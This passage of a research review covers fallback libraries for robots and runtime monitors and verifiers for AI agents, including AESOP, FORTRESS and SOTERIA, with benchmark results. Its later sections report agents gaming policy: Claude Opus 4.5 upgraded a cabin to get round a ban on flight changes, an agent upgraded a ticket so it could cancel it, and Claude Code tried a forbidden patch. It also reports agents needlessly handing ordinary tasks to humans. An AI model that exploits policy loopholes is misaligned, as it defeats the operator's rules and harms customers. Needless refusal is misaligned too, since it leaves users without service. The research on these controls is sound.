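| Fixed runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111 |
| Rules group alerts, model plans repairs | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92 |
| Rules group alerts, model plans repairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 1.7% | 85 |
| Model groups alerts and plans repairs | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 151 |
| Model groups alerts and plans repairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 | 0% | 94 |
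| Free-ranging agent (ReAct) | Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 0.6% | 87 |
| Free-ranging agent (ReAct) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 101 |

The cleanest comparison is between the second and third systems in the table, which use the same model in the same way and differ only in what groups the alerts. Fixed rules grouped them much better with both models. Only 2.8% of the fixed runbook's actions affected services outside the incident, compared with 22% and 35% for the unrestricted agent.

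Yet users would have been better off if nobody had run the fixed runbook. One likely reason is its last rule, which restarts the service after any alert that no other rule covers. This gives the runbook complete coverage, but a restart can interrupt a service without fixing it. A handover would probably do less harm for those alerts.

The repair rates were low partly because the test was harsh. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, about six were active at once, and the systems could start a new round of work only every two minutes. In easier runs with five faults, the free-ranging agent fully handled 16.7% of the faults. Also, neither model is among today's strongest.

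In two of the runs, a service failed because it tried to load a version of its software that didn't exist. The fix was to return to the previous version. The system that combined rules with Kimi K2.5 did this within about three minutes, and the service recovered. In the other run, the coding agent Claude Code found the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before rolling back too late. A short list of remedies would have prevented those attempts if the agent had chosen the right one. The fixed runbook usually responds to a service that fails to start by restarting it, but this service would have tried to load the same missing version again.

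Agents also struggle with incidents that set off no alert. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of hacked computers, along with the security software's alerts, and asked for a report and a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems flagged by the alerts but often missed intrusions that had set off none, and no model fully handled any of the ten cases. A runbook that starts from an alert would miss those intrusions too, so a security team also needs procedures for searching when nothing seems wrong.

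## Robots whose language model picks from fixed recovery plans

A language model can take half a minute to choose a runbook without much harm, but a drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers 75 m in that time. If its landing site is on fire, the drone may have passed every alternative site before the model answers. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced AESOP, a control method that allows for this delay. A language model picks from a fixed list of recovery plans, and the robot's controller ensures that every plan on offer will still work when the answer arrives. Several later systems build on AESOP.

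AESOP is for hazards that depend on what an object means for the task. A drone's controller can work out whether a landing site is within reach, but it may have no way to represent that burning debris covers the site. Engineers could train separate detectors for fire and crowds, but they could never train one for every such hazard.

### A fast detector and a slow selector

The trigger compares what the robot sees now with what it saw on earlier, uneventful trips:

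1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text that lists the objects and where they are.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A program compares these numbers with stored ones from earlier trips. The less the scene resembles anything on record, the higher its anomaly score.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the alarm goes off. In the main tests, 95% of past normal scenes scored below the threshold.

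The whole process takes about a twentieth of a second on a computer small enough for a drone. It can also be more accurate than a large model. In a test with written descriptions of what an air taxi might see, the two best small models classified 93% and 94% of scenes correctly. GPT-4, which had no record of earlier trips to compare with, classified 86% correctly even when it reasoned step by step.

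The detector's accuracy depends on that record and on the object detector. In simulated driving, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% on routes missing from the record. The rate for a version that compared images directly, without turning them into text, rose from 5% to 57%. But the text version received a corrected list of objects in these tests. When it used the object detector's raw output instead, its accuracy was at most 70%.

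An alarm means only that something is unusual, so AESOP asks a larger language model whether it matters. The model answers 0 if the robot can continue, or a number from 1 to *d* to select one of *d* recovery regions. A recovery region is a set of states in which the robot can stay safely for as long as necessary, such as being on the ground in a particular field. (The recoverable region in Simplex is instead the set of states from which a recovery can still begin.) Engineers usually choose the recovery regions by hand, so the regions form a fallback library from which the language model selects.

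### Keeping the options open

The controller plans *T* time steps ahead and assumes that the model will answer within *K* steps, where *K* is smaller than *T*. When the alarm goes off, nobody knows yet which recovery the robot will need. AESOP therefore requires all the recovery plans on offer to begin with the same *K* steps:

*u*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ⱼ(*k*) for *k* = 0, 1, …, *K* − 1

Here *u*ᵢ(*k*) is the command that recovery plan *i* gives at step *k*, and *i* and *j* are any two of the plans. The robot can carry out the shared steps without committing to one plan, and the plans start to differ only when the language model's answer is due.

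In Sinha and colleagues' main example, a drone delivering a package has two alternative landing sites, a parking lot and an open field. It plans 4 seconds ahead and gives the model 1.5 seconds to respond. The drone receives a command every tenth of a second, so the two recovery plans share roughly the first 15 of their 40 commands. During those 1.5 seconds, the drone slows down and descends. The controller chooses to slow down because this keeps both sites within reach, and the behavior was not explicitly programmed.

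A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the two sites are 10 m apart, and the drone can fly between them at up to 2.5 m/s and turn around instantly. After the shared 1.5 seconds, it has 2.5 seconds left, enough to fly 6.25 m, so both sites are within reach only if it is between 3.75 m and 6.25 m from the first. If it was halfway between them when the alarm went off and kept flying toward the second site at full speed, it would be 8.75 m from the first, too far to get back in time.

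The slower the model, the fewer positions there are from which the drone can still reach both sites when the model finishes choosing. If the model needed more than 2 seconds, there would be no such position, and the controller would have to give up one site before the model had chosen.

During normal flight, AESOP applies a looser rule. The first command of the normal plan must also be the first command of at least one recovery plan, so the next step always leaves at least one recovery plan available.

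Sinha and colleagues prove that this works. Their Theorem 1 assumes that at least one recovery is possible at the start and that the model always answers within *K* steps. It then guarantees three things:

- The robot never breaks the limits on its position, speed and commands that the controller knows about.
- At least one recovery is always possible.
- If the model chooses a region, the robot is inside it no later than *T* + 1 steps after the alarm, and stays there.

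The proof works one step at a time. If a recovery plan exists now and the robot carries out its first command, the rest of the plan is still valid. The robot can stay in the recovery region once it gets there, so the controller can always add one more step to the end of the plan. After an alarm, all the available plans share the commands the robot is carrying out, so they all remain valid until the language model's choice arrives.

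In 500 simulated flights, this time with four landing sites, the drone always reached the site that the model chose. A controller that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning a recovery only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The 100% result only confirms the theorem, but the 23% result shows that good fallbacks help little if the robot flies on as usual while the model is choosing.

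### What the theorem leaves open

The robot will reach the region the model chooses, but the model may choose the wrong one. Similarly, Cruise's robotaxi pulled over as instructed when it should have made an emergency stop. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of the model's choices needs further analysis.

The theorem also guarantees only one available recovery during normal flight, so the language model may have no alternatives to choose from. In the experiments, however, several simple recoveries stayed available.

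The guarantee also no longer holds if the model's reply comes too late. For flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average. They set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the replies, so about one reply in 20 should come too late. No reply was late during their flights, but they made only a few flights. They leave open whether a program could choose a fallback when the time runs out.

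The same difficulty arises when a person chooses the plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if handing over to a person takes longer than its remaining safety margin. A wheeled robot can often stand still, and a drone can hover as long as its battery lasts and nothing is coming toward it.

Keeping a recovery within reach also restricts where the robot can go on every trip, even if nothing goes wrong. A drone that flies at 2.5 m/s and plans 4 seconds ahead must stay within 10 m of a landing site, so a straight route needs a site at least every 20 m. Planning a minute ahead would allow sites 300 m apart, but the controller would have to predict the drone's motion and surroundings over a much longer period.

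### How well models choose

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues tested several models on unusual scenes that an air taxi might encounter. Some scenes were dangerous, such as a fighter jet nearby, and others were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Model | Chose a fallback when the scene was dangerous | Chose a fallback when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
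| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, without reasoning | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% |

The models only had to decide between continuing and falling back, so these results don't show whether they could pick the right landing site. GPT-4 was the most accurate when it reasoned first, but it was too slow to use because it took nearly 19 seconds on average and the real drone planned only 10 seconds ahead. The drone therefore relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which missed more dangers in this test and raised almost three times as many false alarms. GPT-3.5 Turbo still chose correctly in the demonstration flights. It selected the second landing box when another drone was standing on the intended one, and a holding zone in the air when both boxes were occupied.

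A more recent test did make models choose between specific recoveries. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design for small autonomous boats. Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization would require such a boat to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator when it leaves the conditions it was built for. The operator may need more than 20 seconds to take over. In the meantime, a program draws up to 15 short paths on the camera image, over open water and with a margin around obstacles. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, picks one of these paths or holds the boat's position.

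The test used 40 harbor scenes with a fire, a person in the water, a flag warning of divers or a sign such as "keep out". At least 11 people rated the options in each scene. An option counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved of it, and one to three of the most popular options counted as best.

| Selector | Acceptable choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% |
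| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

GPT-5's answer for each scene is the majority of three attempts, each taking about 16 seconds. Luck probably inflated its 68% score, and therefore its lead over the fixed rules, because this was the best of 21 model settings tested on only 40 scenes. The 95% interval for the score is 52% to 80%. Still, the result shows that stopping isn't always a safe default, because the raters accepted it in fewer than half of the scenes.

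The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The best description score was 0.87 out of 1, but it isn't directly comparable with the 68% because a language model did the grading and gave partial credit. Many errors came from missing a small flag or a distant swimmer. In other cases, the model recognized the danger and proposed a sensible response, but picked a numbered path that didn't match it. Today's models are stronger than GPT-5 and would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

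Christensen and colleagues also have the boat hold its position if the model times out, returns an invalid answer or gives three different ones. Waiting is easier for a boat that starts from rest and moves at one knot, so they didn't need AESOP's shared steps. In five trials on the water, where staff triggered the alarm by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to answer and an operator then took over with a joystick. The trials showed that the parts work together, but five runs with one kind of hazard give little evidence of how reliable they are.

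### FORTRESS: generating the fallback instead

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), a team that includes three AESOP researchers, later argued that fixed lists are the wrong approach for robots in open environments. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, they call static sets of fallbacks "inadequate" for situations unlike a robot's training data. A drone can't use a safe roof that nobody put on the list, and an approved parking lot may be full of people when the drone needs to land. Their system, FORTRESS, finds its own landing sites and paths in three steps.

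FORTRESS first looks for fallback locations. People write short descriptions of fallback strategies, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks points in the camera image that fit a description, and the software stores their coordinates. FORTRESS queries the model in advance because each query takes 5.82 seconds on average.

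Second, it works out which areas to avoid. A language model lists about ten general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model compares the objects around each location with each danger on the list. A location counts as unsafe if its description is more similar to one of these dangers than almost all descriptions from past safe trips were. For a four-legged robot at a construction site, a person and a ladder were each acceptable, but a person on a ladder was too similar to "worker injury". Each comparison takes about a hundredth of a second.

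Third, once a monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to one of the stored places. Let *θ*ₕ(*x*) be a score that is positive when position *x* is too close to hazard *h*. The planner looks for the path with the lowest value of

max over *h* and *x* of *θ*ₕ(*x*)

and accepts it only if this value is zero or less. One dangerous spot is therefore enough to rule out a path, however safe the rest of it is. If no path to a place is acceptable, the planner tries another place and then another strategy. Planning takes 1.28 seconds on average.

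Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot will follow an accepted path safely if its steering error stays below a known limit and the planner leaves enough margin. The margin must also cover the gaps between the points on the path. Suppose a drone has to stay at least 1.5 m from a fire, and two neighboring points on its path are each 1.7 m from the fire and 2 m apart. The straight line between them can pass about 1.37 m from the fire, even though both points are far enough away.

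The proof assumes the hazard scores are correct, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the second step. On data from the construction site, the best embedding model flagged 82% of the dangerous scenes and cleared 98% of the safe ones. The other two did much worse overall, but the best model for this robot was the worst of the three for boats. The language model o4-mini, when prompted directly, flagged all the dangerous scenes from the site but also 30% of the safe ones.

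### Comparing FORTRESS with AESOP

Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS and AESOP in a simulated city where a drone had to land on a roof. Some roofs had people, fire trucks or traffic cones on them. FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90% of cases, and failed when something dangerous occupied every roof. The version of AESOP in this test flew too close to hazards such as a fire truck or a rooftop party. A third system kept 4 m away from every object, harmless or not, and often found no path.

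This comparison is weaker evidence about fixed lists than it seems. To make it fairer, Ganai and colleagues gave AESOP the roof-finding method from FORTRESS, along with basic collision avoidance. All the systems therefore generated their landing sites and differed mainly in how they identified what to avoid. The test shows that a planner needs information about hazards such as a rooftop party, but not how AESOP would have done with a few roofs that someone had inspected and closed to the public.

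FORTRESS also lacks AESOP's main guarantee. It plans for 1.28 seconds, during which a drone at 2.5 m/s covers 3.2 m, and nothing ensures that a safe path exists when planning starts or still exists when it ends. A designer could combine the two by keeping one inspected site within reach at all times, as AESOP does, while FORTRESS searches for a better option nearby.

### What people vet

People still write FORTRESS's list of strategies, and Ganai and colleagues count this as one of its limitations. The systems therefore differ mainly in what people approve in advance and what they leave to software.

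| System | Approved in advance | Decided at run time |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Recovery regions | Which region, and the path to it |
| Boat system | Rules for a safe path; holding position | The possible paths, and which one to take |
| FORTRESS | Types of place | The places, the hazards and the path |

Approving a place allows the most thorough check. An engineer can visit a field, look for power lines and get the owner's permission. But the check can go out of date, and it covers only that field. Approving a strategy, such as landing on a flat roof, covers every flat roof in a city, including those no engineer has seen, but one of them may be too weak to hold the drone. In the shop's case, approving store credit under $100 is like approving a place, while approving "compensate the customer without sending money" is like approving a strategy. An agent could follow that strategy by sending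 a gift that costs the shop far more than the kettle.

Rules about what to avoid can apply anywhere, but they protect only against hazards that a person or model has identified. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, a new fallback counts as safe under FORTRESS if it isn't close to a known failure. AESOP's standard for regions is stricter because someone must have a positive reason to believe that the robot can stay there.

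*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to restore power after an outage. At each step, a program lists the actions that the network currently allows. The four types of action are reconnecting customers, repairing a line, closing a switch and starting a generator. The model combines actions from a shortlist into several plans, and a simulator checks each plan for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines. The system carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then starts again with an updated list. If the model's output is invalid, a program chooses instead.

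The results also show how much the selector matters when the list stays the same. On the largest test network, with ten actions allowed, the system scored 3.23 for restored power, weighted by priority. A version with the same shortlist and simulator that did all its planning and choosing in one model call scored 2.26, and a conventional search program scored 2.47. The highest-scoring system took about 26 minutes for the ten actions, which may be acceptable for a repair crew but not for a drone.

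### Prepared and improvised recoveries

The most direct evidence on whether a robot should select or generate a recovery comes from robot arms. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model that controls an arm by generating an image of the scene it should bring about, then moving toward it. Before the arm starts, the model generates 12 such images of successive stages of the task. If something goes wrong, such as an object slipping out of place, a small trained selector picks one of up to five stored images as the new target. The arm can then go back a stage, retry or skip ahead.

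Choosing a stored image raised the success rate by 12.3 percentage points compared with generating a new one after the failure. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the model also planning badly when it is in a state unlike its training data. If they are right, a fallback list helps not only because its entries have been vetted, but also because they were prepared before conditions became abnormal.

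| Version | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% |
| Returns to a scene it has already passed through | 62.3% |
| Selects a stored image, with its own trigger | 64.4% |
| Selects a stored image, told when the failure happened | 74.0% |

The trigger matters as much here as it does for AESOP. When the system had to detect the failure itself, it lost more than half of its improvement over the original model. The experiment measured only whether the arm finished its task, and it left out failures that the arm couldn't undo. No person checked the stored images, so they aren't a fallback library in the strict sense. If none of the images suits the situation, the recovery may fail.

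*AEROS* (2026), by contrast, provides some evidence for making new plans. This robot system makes a new plan after every failure, and it did far better than two published systems as the researchers made individual skills less reliable. When each skill failed 90% of the time, AEROS completed 82.3% of tasks and the published systems 27.7%. But these failures were random, so trying again would often work. At a failure rate of 50%, ten attempts at one step would all fail less than once in a thousand times. Repeated attempts may therefore explain the result as much as the new plans do.

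The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because AEROS also uses recovery actions that return the robot's surroundings to a workable state. It therefore isn't always planning from the middle of a failure. Generating a new plan may work well once the robot is back in familiar conditions.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of steps for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot first brakes, using a manoeuvre that engineers have verified for all the conditions it should operate in, so that it is stationary before it has to improvise. It then backs up to the last state in which it had an acceptable action. It searches more widely for a new plan only after that, and asks a human to take control if the search fails.

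*Physical AI* warns that cutting a robot's power can make it drop a load or fall over, so the right first response depends on the machine. A sequence that begins with stopping can also give a robot a low collision rate even if it stops too often to be useful. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore calls for developers to report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate.

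## SOTERIA: agents that build plans from verified procedures

SOTERIA is a system in which a language model plans a task by combining procedures from a library, and a separate program checks the plan before the agent uses any tools. He, Desai and colleagues, at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, introduced it in *SOTERIA* (2026). A drone running AESOP picks one recovery from its list, whereas an agent running SOTERIA can combine several procedures, so a short library can cover many more situations. But two procedures that are each safe may be unsafe together, so the program has to check the whole plan.

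### Rules, contracts and sub-plans

Before an agent can use SOTERIA in a new domain, such as an airline's customer service, someone has to prepare three things:

- Specifications, which turn the airline's policy into formal rules about tool calls. One rule requires the agent to check whether any flight on a reservation has already flown before cancelling it.
- Tool contracts, which state what each tool needs and what it returns. A payment tool might need a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number.
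- Sub-plans, which are standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation. Each has a contract of its own, which guarantees that the procedure either completes the request or safely denies it.

A sub-plan resembles an entry in a fallback library, but the agent also builds its primary plan from sub-plans. If a customer wants to cancel a trip and get a refund, the model writes a short main plan that calls the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan. If the cancellation sub-plan denies the request, the main plan can send the case to a human. The verifier relies on each sub-plan's contract, so it doesn't have to recheck the steps inside.

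A language model drafts the specifications and tool contracts from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add whatever is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three domains, and they ended up with 24, 33 and 41 rules.

The human check matters because models still make mistakes when they write formal rules. *Verus-SpecGym* tested how well models turn descriptions of programming problems into specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks. Faulty specifications left out important assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures, so a second model can't simply replace the human reviewer.

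### Checking a cancellation plan

The airline policy comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. If a customer has already flown part of a trip, the agent must not cancel it and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, the agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. The airline's software doesn't enforce these rules, so it will carry out a forbidden cancellation if the agent requests one.

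He and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a simplified version that has only the rule about flown flights and the 24-hour limit. Suppose that the model proposes this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Read the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Not permitted |
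| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | The plan ends, request completed |
| Not permitted | None | The plan ends, request denied |

The conditions in the third row are guards, which decide where the plan goes next. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every tool call satisfies the tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run obeys every specification. This plan can't get stuck at "Check rules", because a booking is always either at most 24 hours old or older than that. But the plan never checks for flown flights. The specification it breaks is

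∀*c* ∈ Cancel, ∃*c*′ ∈ NoFlown: *c*′ ≺ *c*, *rid*(*c*′) = *rid*(*c*), *result*(*c*′) = true

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c*′ that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none. The symbol ≺ means "comes before", and *rid* is the reservation number.

To test this, SOTERIA adds a log for each kind of call that the rules mention. The logs exist only inside the proof, where Dafny uses them to examine both routes through the plan:

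| Route ends at | Cancellations in the log | Flown checks in the log | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 1 | 0 | No |
| Not permitted | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The route to "Done" contains a cancellation with no earlier check, so Dafny rejects the plan before any tool runs. The model then gets feedback on which rule the plan broke and tries again, up to eight times. The new plan needs both the missing check and a guard that lets the agent cancel only if the check finds no flown flights.

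Checking a plan in advance can also catch omissions that a runtime monitor can't prevent by blocking a call. For example, one rule for office tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't determine whether the agent will read it later, but Dafny can check that every successful route through the plan includes that read.

A plan can leave some decisions to the language model, as long as the answer meets a stated condition, which the software checks when the plan runs. For example, the model can choose which flight to book if the flight has enough seats. Plans can't contain loops, and the proof assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, SOTERIA stops the task because the proof may no longer apply.

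### Default and strict enforcement

The agent may still depart from a verified plan, and sometimes the model runs out of attempts before any plan passes Dafny's checks. If no plan passes, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that Dafny couldn't confirm. To cover both cases, a runtime monitor checks each tool call against the contracts and specifications before the call runs.

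In the default mode, the agent sees the rest of the plan as a flowchart but may call any tool that the monitor allows. If it tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing step. The flowchart shrinks as results come in. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears and only "Not permitted" remains.

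If the monitor blocks a call and the plan offers no other branch, the agent goes back to its own reasoning. It can then improvise, though the monitor still blocks any call that would break a rule. The default mode is therefore looser than a fallback library. (MENTOR has no plan and instead computes the permitted steps from a written manual.)

SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that the plan allows in its current state. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries the lookup just before the cancellation, the default mode allows it because reading a reservation breaks no rule. Strict mode blocks it because the plan permits only the cancellation at that point.

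The strict mode runs without the monitor, so it accepts only fully verified plans. In He and colleagues' worked example, the agent tries to skip the check for flown flights. The software blocks the call and lists the available actions, then the agent follows the plan to the end. This example is the only evidence for the strict mode. All the benchmark results come from the default mode, so nobody has measured how much capability SOTERIA's agent loses when it must follow its plan.

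In one airline test, the model failed to produce a fully verified plan in 3 of 68 planning attempts, even with the sub-plan library. In the strict mode, the agent would have had nothing to run in those three cases.

Tool failures could cause more trouble. If a call fails because of a network timeout, the strict mode reports the error and keeps the agent in the same state to retry. Retrying a lookup is harmless, but retrying the kettle refund risks a double payment, because the agent couldn't check the payment company's ledger first unless the plan allowed that call in the same state.

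### The evaluation

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks. They took 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, in which a language model plays the customer, and 43 file, terminal and document tasks from Toolathlon, a harder benchmark for long office jobs. When *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, the best model completed 38.6% of the full set.

They ran four models with SOTERIA and with each of four alternatives:

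- No guardrail, so the agent has the policy as text and nothing blocks its calls.
- NeMo Guardrails, in which the same language model judges each call before it runs.
- *AgentSpec*, the rule language from the first section, with SOTERIA's specifications translated into its format.
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions on the agent's behavior while it runs.

The main score is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking any specification. Each cell below gives the best score among the four alternatives, followed by SOTERIA's score.

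| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

SOTERIA performed better in all 12 comparisons and never broke a rule. It also completed more airline and retail tasks than the unguarded agent, even when rule violations were ignored. With Opus, the completion rate rose from 64.0% to 88.0% on airline tasks and from 53.5% to 90.4% on retail tasks.

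Much of the gain on retail came from making Opus less cautious. In one task that required exchanging an item, the unguarded agent looked up the customer, the order and the product, repeated several of those lookups and then handed the case to a human. With SOTERIA, the plan listed the exchange as the next step, and the same model completed it. The unguarded agent made the expected change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and handed 23 of those tasks to a human.

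This gain may depend on the low reasoning effort that He and colleagues set for the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 91.9% on the retail tasks at maximum effort, without SOTERIA. The two setups may differ in other ways, and Anthropic's score doesn't subtract violations. Still, the plan seems to have given a model at low effort roughly the performance it would otherwise reach by reasoning longer, so a model already at maximum effort may gain much less.

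The results also come from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and *AgentSpec* 48.0%, with overlapping 95% intervals. For that model, the difference was clearer in the share of tasks without a violation, which was 100% for SOTERIA and 91.2% for *AgentSpec*.

### Contributions of the library, the verifier and the monitor

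The sub-plan library made verified plans much easier to produce. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, He and colleagues compared using the library with making the model write every step itself.

| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that Dafny fully verified | 65 of 68 | 38 of 60 |
| Verified on the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Median number of states in a plan | 8 | 11 |

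The errors that remained with sub-plans were also easier to fix. Most were syntax mistakes, whereas without sub-plans the model often broke a policy rule and had to redesign the plan.

Verified plans did little to prevent violations by themselves, however. Another test added SOTERIA's parts one at a time:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
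|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Success again means completing the task without a violation. Even with verification and sub-plans, the agents committed 12 and 22 violations, presumably because they often departed from their plans. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and produced most of the gain in success. No version had the monitor without a plan, so the test doesn't measure how well the monitor would do alone. The *AgentSpec* comparison comes closest to doing so, but its translated rules let some violations through.

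Checks that relied on the same model as the agent were less dependable. With Opus on the airline tasks, NeMo Guardrails ended with 11 violations, as many as the unguarded agent. Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a similar weakness across 28,080 runs with four models. Asking the models to verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A version that used a conventional program for the checks completed 80.1% of its tasks and broke no constraints.

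### What it costs to run

SOTERIA made conversations more expensive because the model wrote a new plan whenever the customer replied. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which can save money by preventing wasted steps. These are the figures for Opus, with the last two columns dividing the total cost by the number of tasks completed without a violation:

| Benchmark | Per task, unguarded | Per task, SOTERIA | Per success, unguarded | Per success, SOTERIA |
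|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

The relative increase in cost was larger for cheap models. Gemini 3 Flash cost 2 cents per airline task unguarded and 13 cents with SOTERIA. Planning also added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn for Opus in the airline conversations. The added cost and delay are small compared with the harm of a wrongly cancelled trip, but a company with millions of simple requests might want to reuse old plans, which He and colleagues suggest as future work.

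### The rules behind the zero

The monitor blocks calls that would break a specification, and the evaluation counts violations of those same specifications. A score of zero is therefore close to guaranteed for any rule that the monitor can enforce by blocking a call. It confirms that the monitor works but can't show whether the rules are right. (The zero is more informative for rules such as reading a file back, because blocking calls can't make an agent do that.)

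He and colleagues also corrected faulty rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. A company should do the same, but this means the final rules were partly fitted to the test. An agent in a new domain would start with rules that nobody had yet corrected this way.

Some of the published airline rules are still looser than the policy:

| Policy | Published rule |
|---|---|
| An insured customer can cancel if the insurance covers the reason | An insured customer can cancel for any reason |
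| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | Either amount is acceptable for either problem |
| The customer must confirm a change before the agent makes it | None |

Under these rules, an agent could pay $300 to a party of three whose flight was late, when the policy allows only $150, and the evaluation would record no violation. The confirmation rule is missing because the specifications cover only tool calls, and the customer's "yes" is part of the conversation. The benchmark's own scoring checks the final state of the database, so it would probably catch a wrong payment or cancellation, which would lower the success rate rather than count as a violation.

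Correct rules can also leave loopholes. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a ticket to business class so that it could cancel the reservation. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround, but none of their 24 rules forbids it. Under these rules, an agent could still cancel after upgrading the ticket, rereading the reservation and checking whether any flights had been flown.

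Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 using a similar trick on these tasks. The policy bans flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows cabin changes, so the model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. The model stopped doing this when the policy stated that customers must not get such a change by any route. Correcting the loopholes and other faults in the benchmark raised the model's airline score from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to measure whether agents follow policy. SOTERIA's airline results therefore deserve less weight than its retail results.

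Other rules are stricter than the policy, which makes the unguarded agents look worse. The policy forbids cancelling a partly flown trip but doesn't specify how an agent should check whether any flights have been flown. SOTERIA's rules require the agent to call a dedicated tool for this check, but the 14 standard airline tools listed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) don't include one. An agent that read the reservation, saw that every flight was next week and correctly cancelled would count as breaking a rule.

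Two of the rules even restrict handovers. Once the agent has looked up a customer, it must look up one of that customer's reservations before it can transfer the case to a human. A customer with no reservations could get stuck, as could anyone who called while the reservation system was down. Baheri and Wei's filter avoids this problem by always letting the agent halt and hand over.

### The capability cost on Toolathlon

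The evaluation did find a capability cost on Toolathlon. If violations don't count, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks unguarded and 18.6% with SOTERIA. Converting the percentages back into tasks shows how small the numbers are:

| Model | Completed unguarded | Of these, without a violation | Completed with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 of 43 | 1 | 5 of 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 43 | 1 | 7 of 43 |
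| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 43 | 2 | 4 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 43 | 5 | 8 of 43 |

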